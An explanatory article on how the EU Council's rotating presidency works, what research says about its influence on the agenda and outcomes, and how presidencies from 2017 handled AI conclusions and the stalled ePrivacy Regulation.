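# How rotating EU Council presidencies have shaped the agenda on AI and digital rules

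## The Council presidency and how it works

The Council of the European Union is the body in which ministers from the 27 member states negotiate and adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament. Every six months a different country takes over the presidency, and its ministers, ambassadors and officials chair most of the Council's meetings. The main exception is foreign affairs, where the EU's High Representative for foreign policy chairs the ministers' meetings. Each country holds the presidency once every thirteen and a half years, according to the Council's own explainer.

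The similarly named European Council is a separate institution that brings together the heads of state or government and sets the EU's general direction. Its own permanent president, currently António Costa, chairs it instead of the rotating presidency.

Twenty governments held the presidency between January 2017 and December 2026, a decade in which the EU wrote, or tried to write, most of its rules for digital technology. The ePrivacy Regulation would have protected the confidentiality of electronic communications. The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, with a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The child sexual abuse regulation covers how online services find and report abuse material. The Digital Omnibus, the most recent, consists of two Commission proposals of 19 November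 2025, one to amend the AI Act and one to amend the EU's data and privacy rules. Whether it mattered which government held the presidency during work on any of these depends first on what a presidency can do.

### From proposal to law

A digital law starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which sends its proposal to the Council and the Parliament at the same time. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the two have equal power, so neither can pass the law without the other. According to the European Parliament, the procedure applies to 85 policy areas.

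Inside the Council, the proposal goes first to a working party, a group of national officials who read it article by article. Most digital files go to the working party on telecommunications. An official from the presidency country chairs the group and does most of the chair's drafting at this stage. After the delegations comment, the presidency writes a compromise text, a new version of the proposal with the changes it thinks will win over enough countries. The delegations then debate this version instead of the Commission's.

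The General Secretariat of the Council's *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), a guide by the Council's permanent staff for incoming chairs, explains that the chair can ask for written comments, talk to delegations one by one between meetings, and take an informal poll. Nobody votes formally at this level. Diplomats call the private talks "confessionals", and Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, explains that they are valuable because the chair learns what each government wants and where it will refuse to move. No other delegation has both this knowledge and control of the draft text.

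When the chair judges that officials have done what they can on a file, it sends the file to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. Coreper meets in two halves. The deputy ambassadors prepare telecommunications and internal-market files, while the ambassadors handle justice and home affairs, including the child sexual abuse regulation. Coreper settles most Council positions before ministers discuss them. A speaker at the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for corporate lobbyists and public-affairs staff, called it the "engine room". A text on which the ambassadors agree usually goes to ministers as an "A item", which they approve without discussion. Unresolved points go up as "B items" for ministers to debate. Ministers deliberate and vote on draft laws in public.

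The result is a general approach, the Council's agreed position before it talks to the Parliament. Sometimes Coreper alone grants a negotiating mandate, without ministers debating the text at that stage. The Council can adopt a general approach before the Parliament has a position. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* notes that this lets the Parliament know where governments stand.

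The presidency, the Parliament's negotiators and the Commission then settle a final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. The treaties do not prescribe them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) traces the practice to three-way meetings under the German presidency of 1994, which became standard under the Spanish presidency a year later. *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (Vaznonytė, 2022) cites a count in which the share of laws involving a trilogue rose from under 10% in 2005 to about 75% in 2016.

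The presidency negotiates with the Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. The next presidency may sit in as an observer, but the other governments depend on what the chair reports back. The chair can concede only what its mandate allows, and it has to bring the result back to the other governments. According to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*, any deal stays informal until the Parliament and the Council have each approved it. Lawyer-linguists then finalise the wording in every official language, the presidents of the two institutions sign the law, and it appears in the EU's Official Journal. If the institutions cannot agree at this first reading, the Parliament examines the Council's position at a second reading and can approve, reject or amend it.

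### What the chair decides, and who can overrule it

Much of the presidency's formal power is control over the Council's time. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), the incoming presidency announces its meeting dates seven months before its term begins and circulates draft agendas for all ministerial meetings a week before it starts. During meetings, it decides the order of items and the time for each. It can also limit speaking time, require amendments in writing, and ask delegations with the same view to choose one speaker.

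The presidency also decides when to vote, since the Council votes on the initiative of its chair. The chair can postpone a vote if there is no majority, and has strong reason to call one quickly if a majority might not last.

The same rules also limit the presidency's powers. Any member state, or the Commission, can put an item on the agenda by sending its request and the documents at least 16 days before the meeting. They can also ask for a vote, which the chair must hold if a majority of the Council's members back the request. The Council can overturn the chair's arrangements for running a meeting. The presidency also needs the agreement of the Council or Coreper before it sends the Parliament a letter stating a Council position. A chair can therefore stall a file only while most other governments accept the delay.

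The presidency cannot propose laws, because that right belongs to the Commission. A presidency that wants new rules on AI has to persuade the Commission to draft them. The Commission also keeps some control over its text afterwards, because the Council generally needs unanimity to change a proposal when the Commission objects.

The president of the European Council, not the rotating presidency, drafts the agenda for leaders' summits, in close cooperation with the leader of the presidency country and the president of the Commission. The rotating presidency ran those summits until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, and Vaznonytė treats losing them as one of the biggest changes to the rotating presidency.

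The chair gets no extra vote, and it inherits most of its work. Vaznonytė estimates that the emphasis presidencies give to different policy issues varies by about 30% on average, and that the rest comes from earlier chairs. The AI Act, for example, passed through seven presidencies between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the Council's final vote in May 2024, so no single government can claim to have written the Council's side of it.

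### The honest broker

By convention, the presidency acts as an "honest broker", seeking agreement among all member states. According to the General Secretariat of the Council, it must be neutral and impartial and cannot favour its own preferences or those of any other country. The presidency country sends a separate delegate to speak for it. The Secretariat tells chairs to agree with this delegate before the meeting on how they will work together, so that they neither collude openly nor contradict each other. According to the handbook, chairs who present their own country's views damage their authority.

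According to the same handbook, a presidency can be neutral only up to a point. It chooses its priorities, and when talks stall it should offer a compromise, which "inevitably means that political choices have to be made". Redrafting a disputed article, for example, requires settling on a position.

The handbook also has no legal force. Häge points out that the treaties say almost nothing about the presidency's powers, which developed through informal norms and habit, and that other governments can fall back on the formal rules if they dislike what a chair is doing. A chair therefore acts fairly mostly because it needs the other governments' votes now and will sit under their chairmanship later. This constraint is real but soft, and in the second half of 2026 it became the subject of an open dispute over Ireland's presidency.

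### Trios and the permanent staff

Each presidency lasts only six months, so the Council has two ways of smoothing the handovers. The first is the trio, a group of three consecutive presidencies that agree a programme for their combined 18 months. They draft it with the Commission and the president of the European Council and present it to ministers at least a month before the first of the three takes over.

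In practice the programme is only loosely binding. Vaznonytė notes that trios mix countries from different parts of Europe, which tends to produce broad programmes, and that the text is often out of date by the third country's turn. Trio members can also stand in for one another, and this practical help may matter more than the programme. When Malta, a small country, took the chair in January 2017, the Council let its trio partners, Slovakia and the Netherlands, run some working parties. Agence Europe's *Malta entrusts chairmanship of certain working groups to other countries* (2016) lists nuclear questions and export credits among them. The rules also allow an incoming presidency to chair working-party meetings up to six months before its term on a file that will mostly fall within that term.

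The second is the General Secretariat, the Council's permanent staff. Its officials sit at the chair's left in every meeting and write the agendas and reports. Before each Coreper meeting, they give the chair a private brief with tactical advice and possible elements of a compromise. They also help draft the presidency's compromise texts, including the substance. The Secretariat's Legal Service gives independent legal opinions. When a country with a few dozen digital officials takes over a 100-page regulation halfway through, the Secretariat's staff remember why a given clause reads as it does. Some of the work credited to a presidency is therefore probably the Secretariat's, though outsiders can rarely tell which parts.

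### Counting votes

Most EU laws need a qualified majority in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* gives the two conditions, and a text has to meet both:

- at least 55% of member states vote for it, which means 15 of the 27
- those states have at least 65% of the EU's population between them

The population condition does not apply if fewer than four countries vote against. A minority that blocks on population therefore needs at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's people. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

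The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the 2026 population shares at 18.47% for Germany, 15.18% for France and 13.19% for Italy. If all three opposed a text and the other 24 countries supported it, the supporters would represent 53.16% of the population, well short of 65%. The text would still pass, because three countries are too few to block it.

If Malta, with 0.13% of the population, joins the three largest states in opposing a text, four countries are against it, its supporters represent only 53.03% of the population, and it fails. Any other country would have the same effect, and abstaining would be enough. A presidency opposed by all three therefore has to win back at least one of them or be certain that no other country will join them, which is risky to count on.

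Small countries cannot block a proposal on population without a large partner. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden together have 6.25% of the EU's population, and even the 20 smallest member states, from Belgium down, have only about 25.8%. Small states can block by number of votes, because 13 votes against leave only 14 in favour, one short of the 15 required. The 13 smallest states could do this with under 10% of the EU's people, but 12 could not. It is hard to get 13 governments to hold the same position on a technical file while the chair offers each of them something in private.

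### The presidencies from 2017 to 2027

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 laying down measures for the implementation* (2009), as amended, sets the order of presidencies until 2030. According to the Council, the United Kingdom was due to hold the presidency in the second half of 2017 but gave up its turn, and Estonia took its place. The population shares below are all for 2026 so that the countries are comparable. Malta was the last member of an earlier trio with the Netherlands and Slovakia. From Estonia onwards, each set of three rows is one trio.

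| Term | Presidency | Share of EU population (%) | Main digital file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2017 | Malta | 0.13 | ePrivacy Regulation |
| Jul–Dec 2017 | Estonia | 0.30 | ePrivacy Regulation |
| Jan–Jun 2018 | Bulgaria | 1.42 | ePrivacy Regulation |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | Austria | 2.03 | ePrivacy Regulation |
| Jan–Jun 2019 | Romania | 4.21 | ePrivacy Regulation |
| Jul–Dec 2019 | Finland | 1.24 | ePrivacy Regulation |
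| Jan–Jun 2020 | Croatia | 0.86 | ePrivacy Regulation |
| Jul–Dec 2020 | Germany | 18.47 | ePrivacy Regulation; conclusions on AI |
| Jan–Jun 2021 | Portugal | 2.38 | ePrivacy Regulation (negotiating mandate) |
| Jul–Dec 2021 | Slovenia | 0.47 | Digital Services Act (general approach) |
| Jan–Jun 2022 | France | 15.18 | Digital Services Act (deal with Parliament) |
| Jul–Dec 2022 | Czechia | 2.42 | AI Act (general approach) |
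| Jan–Jun 2023 | Sweden | 2.34 | AI Act (start of trilogues) |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | Spain | 10.86 | AI Act (deal with Parliament) |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | Belgium | 2.63 | AI Act (adoption) |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | Hungary | 2.11 | Child sexual abuse regulation |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | Poland | 8.29 | Child sexual abuse regulation |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | Denmark | 1.32 | Child sexual abuse regulation (negotiating mandate) |
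| Jan–Jun 2026 | Cyprus | 0.22 | Digital Omnibus (changes to the AI Act) |
| Jul–Dec 2026 | Ireland | 1.20 | Digital Omnibus |
| Jan–Jun 2027 | Lithuania | 0.64 | Term begins on 1 January 2027 |

Seventeen of these 21 countries have less than 5% of the EU's population, and six have less than 1%. Italy, the third-largest member state, is not among them and will not hold the presidency until 2028.

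## What research has found about a presidency's influence

Until the early 2000s, most scholars doubted that the presidency did much for the country holding it. They called it *responsabilité sans pouvoir*, responsibility without power. They had good grounds, since the chair had limited formal powers and inherited most of its agenda, and a crisis could take up whatever time remained.

Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, argued that the view of the presidency as weak rested on too narrow an idea of influence. The presidency cannot propose laws, but it can affect what the Council spends its time on. Tallberg identified three ways it does this, which he called agenda-setting, agenda-structuring and agenda exclusion. He drew his examples mainly from the six presidencies between 1999 and 2001.

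### Three ways to shape the agenda

Tallberg uses "agenda-setting" to mean raising an issue that the Council is not yet dealing with. For example, Finland had spent years trying to interest other governments in a "northern dimension" to the EU's external relations. When Finland held the presidency in the second half of 1999, it included the initiative in its work programme, put it on the agendas of several groups of ministers, and organised seminars and a ministerial conference on it.

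Agenda-structuring means giving an issue more or less weight. Sweden, which had long promoted environmental policy, held the Council presidency in the first half of 2001. It secured agreement on an EU strategy for sustainable development at the Göteborg summit that June, and the summit's conclusions covered the subject at length.

Agenda exclusion means keeping an issue off the agenda. Häge's review of the field gives the example of Germany, which in early 1999 inherited an informal agreement on a directive about scrapped cars. The German government went back on the agreement, postponed formal adoption to the end of its term, and used the time to gather a new blocking minority. Vaznonytė notes that a presidency can also exclude an issue quietly, by staying silent on it or by putting forward proposals that the other governments are bound to refuse.

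Not all of these findings apply to the presidencies since 2017. Vaznonytė argues that agenda-setting has almost disappeared since the Lisbon Treaty, partly because the rotating chair no longer runs the leaders' summits and partly because each trio of presidencies has an 18-month programme. Sweden's success at Göteborg, for instance, depended on a summit that a Swedish prime minister would not chair today. Agenda-structuring and agenda exclusion remain possible because the chair still controls the Council's timetable.

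### Control of time and control of text

All three of Tallberg's forms concern attention. *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge, 2017) distinguishes this ability, which it calls scheduling power, from proposal-making power. Scheduling power is control over what the Council discusses, when, and for how long. Proposal-making power is influence over the content of a law, which the chair exercises by drafting the compromise texts.

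Other governments accept that a presidency will favour some files. Few would object if it held ten working-party meetings on AI where its predecessor held five, but it would break the norm of neutrality if it used those meetings to write its own national position into the text. Its compromise texts have authority only by custom, because no formal rule gives it a special right to amend a proposal.

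Other governments also have less reason to resist a presidency's scheduling choices than its changes to a text. A government whose favourite file has to wait loses six months at most, and forcing the issue onto the agenda would annoy the chair for little gain. A slanted article in a regulation could harm that government's interests for years, so it has a strong reason to table a counter-proposal. Häge therefore expects presidencies to find scheduling power much easier to use than power over the text. The evidence mostly supports this, although the two powers are connected, because a file that never gets a meeting cannot change.

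### How much of the agenda changes with the chair

Häge measured scheduling power with the Council's own meeting records. The General Secretariat supplied lists containing 78,959 entries for 1995 to 2014. Häge kept the working-party meetings, sorted them into 17 policy areas, and worked out each area's share of total meeting time for every month except August, when the Council hardly meets. That gave 220 months and 40 presidencies. After removing the long-term trend, Häge modelled each area as follows:

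share of meeting time = average + presidency effect + calendar-month effect + residual

The figure of interest is the presidency's part of the variance, V:

V(presidency) ÷ [V(presidency) + V(calendar month) + V(residual)]

If chairs simply followed an inherited timetable, this would be close to zero. In most areas it was not.

| Policy area | Variance tied to presidency periods (%) |
|---|---|
| Research | 37 |
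| Telecommunications | 29 |
| Development | 29 |
| Fisheries | 28 |
| Transport | 10 |
| Education, youth and culture | 6 |
| Environment | 0 |

Telecommunications, which here includes the "information society", is the area closest to the digital files, and presidencies changed its share of meeting time more than that of most other areas. A typical presidency raised or lowered the share by about 29% of its average. If telecommunications normally took 4% of the Council's working-party time, it would take roughly 5.2% under one presidency and 2.8% under another. The estimated effect for environment is zero, possibly because a single working party handles all domestic environmental law and meets every week whoever holds the presidency.

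Häge calls the analysis a "hoop test", meaning that a result near zero would have ruled out scheduling power, but a high one only leaves it possible. The data do not measure what each government wanted, so a burst of new Commission proposals during one term would look the same as the presidency pursuing its own priorities. Small policy areas may also fluctuate more simply because they are small. The records stop in 2014, before any of the digital files considered here reached the Council.

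Case studies provide some of the missing evidence linking a presidency's priorities to the meetings it schedules. Andreas Warntjen followed a set of occupational health and safety proposals through 12 presidencies and found that those that made the proposals a priority scheduled more working-party meetings. Häge compared six other decisions and found a similar pattern, with presidencies also involving ministers earlier and opening trilogues sooner on their priority files.

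To measure priorities more broadly, Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, hand-coded presidency work programmes from 1997 to 2017. The doctoral thesis behind the article, *Many Policies, Little Time*, covers 40 programmes, from Luxembourg's to Malta's. Vaznonytė assigned each relevant sentence or part of a sentence to a policy topic and calculated the topic's share of the programme. Raw counts would have been misleading because the programmes range from 1,510 words (Britain, 2005) to 27,488 (Italy, 2014).

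How much a government cared about an issue was the best predictor of how much its presidency programme stressed it, a connection Häge could not test. Emphasis also changed less from one programme to the next after the Lisbon Treaty. However, one person did all the coding, and a programme is only a statement of intent. Vaznonytė points out that a presidency may stress a topic only because a file is nearly finished and it wants the credit.

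Cross and Vaznonytė (2020), in *Can we do what we say we will do?*, found that the Council legislated more efficiently in the areas that the chair had stressed, but that this depended on how effective the chair's government was at home. Well-organised administrations had much more success than weak ones in turning their priorities into laws. The effect was independent of the Commission's own priorities.

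Vaznonytė cites work by Philippe van Gruisen and Christophe Crombez showing that the Commission times its proposals for presidencies whose priorities are close to its own. Some of a chair's apparent productivity may therefore come from the Commission's timing. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, argue that law-making also speeds up when national leaders name a law as a priority in their summit conclusions.

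A well-known 2013 study by Petya Alexandrova and Arco Timmermans found that governments' favourite topics did not take up a significantly larger share of European Council conclusions when they held the presidency than when they did not. The study, which is also a chapter of Alexandrova Petrova's *Agenda Setting in the European Council* (2014), covered 25 presidencies held by Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom between 1976 and 2008. Alexandrova and Timmermans identified each government's priorities by sorting its annual policy speeches into 22 topics, and they sorted the conclusions in the same way. The difference was not significant for any of the five countries.

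The governments' agendas resembled the summits' agenda whichever country held the presidency. Each extra percentage point of the Dutch speech given to a topic was associated with 0.44 points more in the summit conclusions, compared with 0.20 for the French speech. The correlation between a government's agenda and the summits' agenda also varied widely between presidencies, and was 0.74 under Britain in 1998 but 0.09 under France in 2000.

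This is good evidence against the idea that chairs used to run the summits in their own interests. It is much weaker evidence about digital law in the Council, because a comparison of 22 broad topics would miss a presidency's influence on a single regulation. Science and technology also rarely received more than a small share of the leaders' attention.

### Whether the chair moves the outcome

Most statistical work on the content of laws uses a dataset that Robert Thomson and colleagues built from interviews with experts. For each disputed issue in a proposal, the experts placed every government's position, the existing situation and the final result on a scale. Researchers can then test whether the result was closer than otherwise expected to the position of the country that held the presidency when the Council adopted the law.

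Studies by Thomson, by Warntjen, and by Jelmer Schalk and colleagues all found that holding the presidency gives a government extra influence over EU decisions. Schalk's group split the process into four stages, two before the Commission published its proposal and two in the Council, and found the chair's advantage at the last stage, when the Council votes. The government that presides over the vote may therefore gain more than the governments that did the earlier drafting. The effect is modest, and Javier Arregui and Thomson suggested that it may have shrunk after the EU's 2004 enlargement.

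This could plausibly happen in several ways. Under qualified majority voting, the chair does not need every government's support, so it can choose the text it likes best among those that could pass. It also talks privately with each delegation, so if it says a deal depends on a certain clause, the others may not be able to tell whether that is true. Vaznonytė sees the same problem in trilogues, where a chair can bring back a text close to its own wishes and present it as a "hard fought" compromise with the Parliament.

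Mareike Kleine raises the most damaging objection. A chair that disagrees with most of the Council knows that nobody will trust its compromises, so it tends not to pursue the proposal. Britain strongly opposed a proposed directive on working time when it took the chair in 1992, and it stalled the talks. The directive passed in 1993 under other chairs. Laws therefore tend to reach a vote when the presiding government already agrees with them. In a dataset of adopted laws, that government will appear to have got its way even if holding the chair gave it no extra influence.

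Häge raises a second problem: the experts may have confused what a government said as chair with what it wanted as a member state.

Kleine's objection only partly applies to budget studies, because a chair cannot easily shelve a budget. Deniz Aksoy found that countries holding the presidency during budget negotiations received a larger share of the money. Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov found that presidencies steered more development aid to their former colonies. Häge finds these results puzzling, since the other governments could see who gained from a budget and could have rejected it.

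Detailed case studies give a more sceptical picture. During a German presidency in the 1990s, Germany tried at the last minute to bring a directive on industrial pollution closer to its own standards. The other governments resisted fiercely, although parts of the change reached the final text. In 2007 Germany dropped its accommodating line on Russia to build a position that eastern members could support. The clearest successes were Germany's on farm spending in 1999 and France's on the Nice Treaty in 2000. Both involved negotiations among national leaders chaired by one of the largest member states, so it is hard to tell how much of the influence came from holding the presidency and how much from the country's own power.

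Overall, the research supports scheduling power fairly well. Influence over content is probably real but small, and the statistical studies probably overstate it.

### Small states in the chair

The large-country cases don't show how holding the presidency affects a state with little influence of its own. In *Doing the Same With Different Results*, Kočí and Antal (2024) compared Austria, Finland, Slovakia and Czechia, and argue that small and medium-sized countries seem to gain more from the presidency because others more readily accept them as honest brokers. Häge hypothesizes that large states may break the neutrality norm more openly, because smaller countries will need their goodwill later and hesitate to object.

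In a 2009 book on small states that hold the presidency, Simone Bunse stresses the limits on their influence, such as business inherited from earlier presidencies, unexpected events and unstable politics at home. A small state may also decide that helping members reach agreement serves it better than getting its own way.

Staff and budget also matter. Kočí and Antal count a presidency staff of under 200 as low and over 300 as high, and a budget under €60 million as low and over €80 million as high. Their point fits Cross and Vaznonytė's finding that the quality of a country's government determines how much its presidency gets done. Even a well-organised small country has about as much to read as a large one when it handles a regulation as long as the AI Act.

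Vaznonytė's work on crises covers two states that faced the same problem in succession. Latvia chaired for the first time in early 2015, as migration to Europe rose. It convened ministers promptly but mostly did preparatory work for the European Council and the Commission. Luxembourg chaired next, for the twelfth time, with more staff and six more months of warning. It called more meetings and pushed through a qualified-majority decision to relocate migrants, against the votes of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and Czechia. Experience and preparation might explain the difference, but size cannot, since both states are small.

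Croatia, another first-time chair, activated the EU's crisis-response arrangements in January 2020, early in the COVID-19 outbreak. It also called informal meetings of transport, telecommunications and tourism ministers. Two of those subjects were already among its priorities, and tourism is central to its economy. Vaznonytė concludes that urgent situations let small states lead in ways they normally could not, especially when a shock affects all countries similarly. Disagreement in the Council tends to grow when the effects are unequal. However, four presidencies are not much evidence for a general rule. The Commission was also active in the first half of 2020, adopting 291 decisions and other acts on the pandemic.

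### What the trio adds

In principle, the trio should reduce all these differences between chairs. Van Gruisen (2019), in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*, used 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012 to test whether it speeds up Council decisions. The requirement for a joint 18-month agenda began in January 2007, almost three years before the Lisbon Treaty took effect, so van Gruisen could separate its effect from those of the treaty's other changes.

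The Council reached first agreements faster after the trio system began. Disagreement among governments also slowed decisions less than before, perhaps because three different countries had already settled some arguments while drafting their programme. The evidence is not conclusive, because Germany took the chair and Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in the same month. An alternative statistical model also gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

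For *Playing for the same team?*, de Wolff (2016) interviewed 37 people about EU sport policy under three trios, which are groups of three consecutive presidencies. The study found that governments could still promote national priorities while the arrangement encouraged continuity. Some trio partners also backed one another in negotiations, which de Wolff calls "trio solidarity". A small state with two willing partners may therefore have a little more help than its six-month term suggests, but cooperation varied a lot between trios.

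### Four tests for a single file

Averages over hundreds of laws cannot show whether a particular government changed a particular article. Four questions help with that:

1. **Did the text change when the chair changed?** If a new presidency's first compromise text repeats its predecessor's wording, the new chair inherited the idea.
2. **Did the change match the chair's known preference?** The best evidence dates from before the term, such as a position paper or written comments in the working party. Once in the chair, a government is supposed to speak for the Council.
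3. **Did the change survive to the final law?** A later presidency, the Parliament or the Commission may have removed it.
4. **Would a majority have wanted it anyway?** If most governments had already asked for the change, the chair wrote down an agreement that it did not create.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because governments seldom publish what they say in working parties. It is also where Kleine's objection applies, because a chair that wants what the majority wants will pass the first three tests without having influenced anything.

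Detecting influence through delay takes a slightly different approach, because a shelved file produces no new text. The evidence is a gap in meetings, or a postponed vote, that begins and ends with one presidency. Germany's handling of the scrapped-cars directive in 1999 is a strong case by this standard. The delay began when Germany took the chair, it suited the German position, and the other governments had already agreed to go ahead.

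## 2017 to 2022: early AI conclusions, the stalled ePrivacy Regulation and the Digital Services Act

When Estonia held the presidency in the second half of 2017, the Council had no AI law to negotiate, so a presidency interested in AI could only try to get other governments to discuss it. A presidency could host an informal summit and choose its topic, and Estonia's prime minister, Jüri Ratas, invited the EU's leaders to a Digital Summit in Tallinn on 29 September.

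### From the Tallinn summit to a request for an AI policy

Ratas published conclusions under his own name a week later. The text, which Council of the EU staff circulated as *Tallinn Digital Summit (29 September 2017)* (2017), deals mostly with digital public services, cybersecurity, 5G networks, skills and data. It mentions AI twice. One passage lists AI with big data and blockchain among the technologies that industry should take up faster. The other says that better access to data would help companies develop AI, provided that standards of ethics and data protection stay high. Ratas did not ask for rules on AI. According to Agence Europe's *Estonia publishes conclusions document for Tallinn Digital Summit*, he also avoided dwelling on how to tax internet companies, the question the leaders had disagreed on.

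Less than three weeks later, on 19 October, the European Council (2017) called the Ratas conclusions "an excellent basis for further work" and named AI and blockchain as trends to address with "a sense of urgency". It invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018. The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), in late April, and then drew up a coordinated plan with the member states. In that plan, the Commission wrote that AI had been high on the Council's agenda since the Estonian summit.

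This gives Estonia a little too much credit. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the coordinated plan on the development and use* (2019) trace the plan's origins to a Commission paper on industrial policy of 13 September 2017. That paper described AI as a tool for upgrading industry, sixteen days before the leaders met in Tallinn. The request itself appears only in the leaders' October text, which the president of the European Council was responsible for drafting.

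Estonia's influence is much easier to see on digital government, the subject it was best known for. Both the Ratas text and the October conclusions call for one-stop public services and for the "once-only" principle, under which people give the state the same information only once. The leaders also asked governments to carry out a declaration on e-government that ministers had made in Tallinn. AI probably benefited from the attention Estonia had won for digital policy, though the Commission was already inclined to do what the summit invited it to do.

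### Germany's AI text and the word "gender"

In 2020 there was still no draft AI law, although the Commission had set out its ideas in a white paper that February. The Council adopts conclusions each year on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Germany, which took over the Council presidency in July 2020, made AI and digital change the subject of that year's conclusions.

Such conclusions are political statements with no legal force, and the Council adopts them by consensus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency conclusions* (2020) describe how consensus failed. Officials discussed the scope on 14 July, two weeks into the German term, and worked through a draft at two video meetings in September. Ambassadors took it up on 5 and 7 October. By then only one government still objected to the term "gender equality", arguing that neither the EU treaties nor the Charter uses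 the word "gender". Others refused to delete the term, pointing out that the Council had used it in conclusions adopted only months earlier.

The Council's document does not name the government. Agence Europe's *Adoption of EU Council Presidency conclusions on Charter of Fundamental Rights and* identified it as Poland, and a spokesperson for the Polish government confirmed this to Research Professional News. According to Agence Europe, justice ministers did not discuss the text on 9 October and only heard a report from the presidency.

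Germany could not satisfy both Poland, which objected to the term, and the governments that insisted on keeping it. On 21 October it issued the whole text as "presidency conclusions" and recorded that 26 delegations supported it or did not object. Presidency conclusions commit only the government in the chair, whereas Council conclusions represent the position of all 27 member states. Poland's objection would have made no difference under qualified majority voting, but the consensus requirement allowed one country to stop the text from becoming Council conclusions over a word that had little to do with AI.

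The substance survived intact, though little of it was new. The text supported the Commission's plan for requirements on documentation, testing and accountability, which had been published before Germany took the chair. On facial recognition and mass surveillance, it mentioned the debate over possible bans without taking a side, and asked for clear legal requirements before anyone used such systems. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly followed its own white paper. The German text was useful in showing, before that proposal, that governments accepted the general direction, but it is hard to find an article of the later law that originated in it.

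### What blocked the ePrivacy Regulation

While these discussions about AI went on, the Council was also struggling with binding legislation. The Commission had proposed the ePrivacy Regulation on 10 January 2017, ten days into Malta's presidency, to replace a directive from 2002. The proposal covered calls, emails and messages, including those sent through apps. It also covered access to information on people's phones and computers, including cookies, the small files that websites store there. It was meant to apply alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which began to apply in May 2018.

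The Parliament was ready to negotiate on 26 October 2017. The Council needed more than three years longer, because governments disagreed on several points at once:

- **Metadata.** This is information about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where. Some governments wanted a closed list of purposes for which telecoms companies could use it. Others wanted flexible grounds like those in the GDPR, so that companies could develop new services.
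- **Cookies.** Many news sites live on advertising. Governments argued over whether such a site could refuse entry to readers who declined cookies.
- **Data retention.** Governments wanted to be sure that the regulation would not stop them from requiring companies to keep communications data for the police.
- **Child abuse images.** Companies scan messages for this material, and the new confidentiality rules could have made that illegal. Governments broadly agreed that the EU should deal with the problem and disagreed about whether this was the right law in which to do it.

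Data retention was especially awkward for the chair because a separate group under the justice ministers handled it. Telecommunications officials were trying to finish the law while waiting for that group's answer.

National leaders gave the ePrivacy proposal little help. In their October 2017 conclusions, they set deadlines for agreement on geo-blocking, audiovisual media, parcel delivery, non-personal data and telecoms rules, and asked for priority on copyright and digital contracts. They did not name ePrivacy, which was covered only by a general call to complete the EU's digital single market strategy by the end of 2018. The proposal's slow passage after that fits Bressanelli and colleagues' argument that laws move faster when leaders name them.

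### What each chair tried

Malta, Estonia and Bulgaria reported progress to ministers but did not get near a common position. Austria went further in the second half of 2018, making two large changes to the Commission's text, which it described in its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). It removed the article on privacy settings in browsers and apps, after complaints about the burden on their makers and doubts that the article would spare users repeated consent requests. It also introduced "compatible processing", an idea from the GDPR that would let a company holding metadata for one purpose use it for a closely related one, subject to safeguards.

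Many delegations said the text was improving, although several still wanted a closed list. Romania, which held the next presidency, also ended its term with a progress report.

Finland made the most determined attempt to agree a Council position on the ePrivacy Regulation. Its presidency put the proposal on the working party's agenda ten times in the second half of 2019 and produced eight compromise texts, according to its own report (Council of the EU, 2019). It added a permanent legal basis for detecting child abuse images, changed several articles to protect future data-retention rules, and redrafted the passages on websites that depend on advertising. It then asked the deputy ambassadors to back a general approach.

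Member states refused to back Finland's ePrivacy text on 22 November 2019. Agence Europe's *Member States do not agree on ePrivacy Regulation* reported 14 governments against, including France and Italy, and nine in favour. Finland needed the support of 16 of the EU's 28 members at the time. The Croatian and German presidencies later dated the refusal to 27 November, but the committee's minutes, the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2019), list the item under the 22nd.

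The minutes also contain a statement by the Netherlands, which supported the Finnish text but objected to one passage. It could have allowed tracking cookies without consent by treating them as "necessary" for a service funded by advertising. The Dutch government considered this weaker than the GDPR and asked Finland to delete it. Finland had therefore lost a majority of governments while making concessions that troubled some of its supporters.

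Croatia concluded that the old text could not be fixed. In the first half of 2020 it proposed letting companies process metadata, and read or store information on people's devices, on the ground of "legitimate interests". Under the GDPR, this ground lets a company process personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person's rights. Croatia added safeguards, including an impact assessment, a right to object and a ban on building individual profiles, and removed several narrower permissions that it thought the new ground would cover. It reported that the first reactions were "rather mixed" (Council of the EU, 2020). Some governments wanted the closed list of permissions back, while others wanted to move even closer to the GDPR. The COVID-19 pandemic then stopped the working party's meetings on the file, and the June meeting of ministers did not take place.

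Germany took over in July 2020 and reversed direction. Its compromise text removed legitimate interests and set out detailed cases in which companies could process metadata. It deleted provisions on data retention after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the subject on 6 October. It also dropped Finland's article on child abuse images, because the Commission had by then proposed a separate temporary law to let companies continue scanning for them. The German progress report of November 2020 shows broad support for removing legitimate interests, but many governments wanted Finland's data-retention provisions back, and many thought the 2019 Finnish text was a better starting point.

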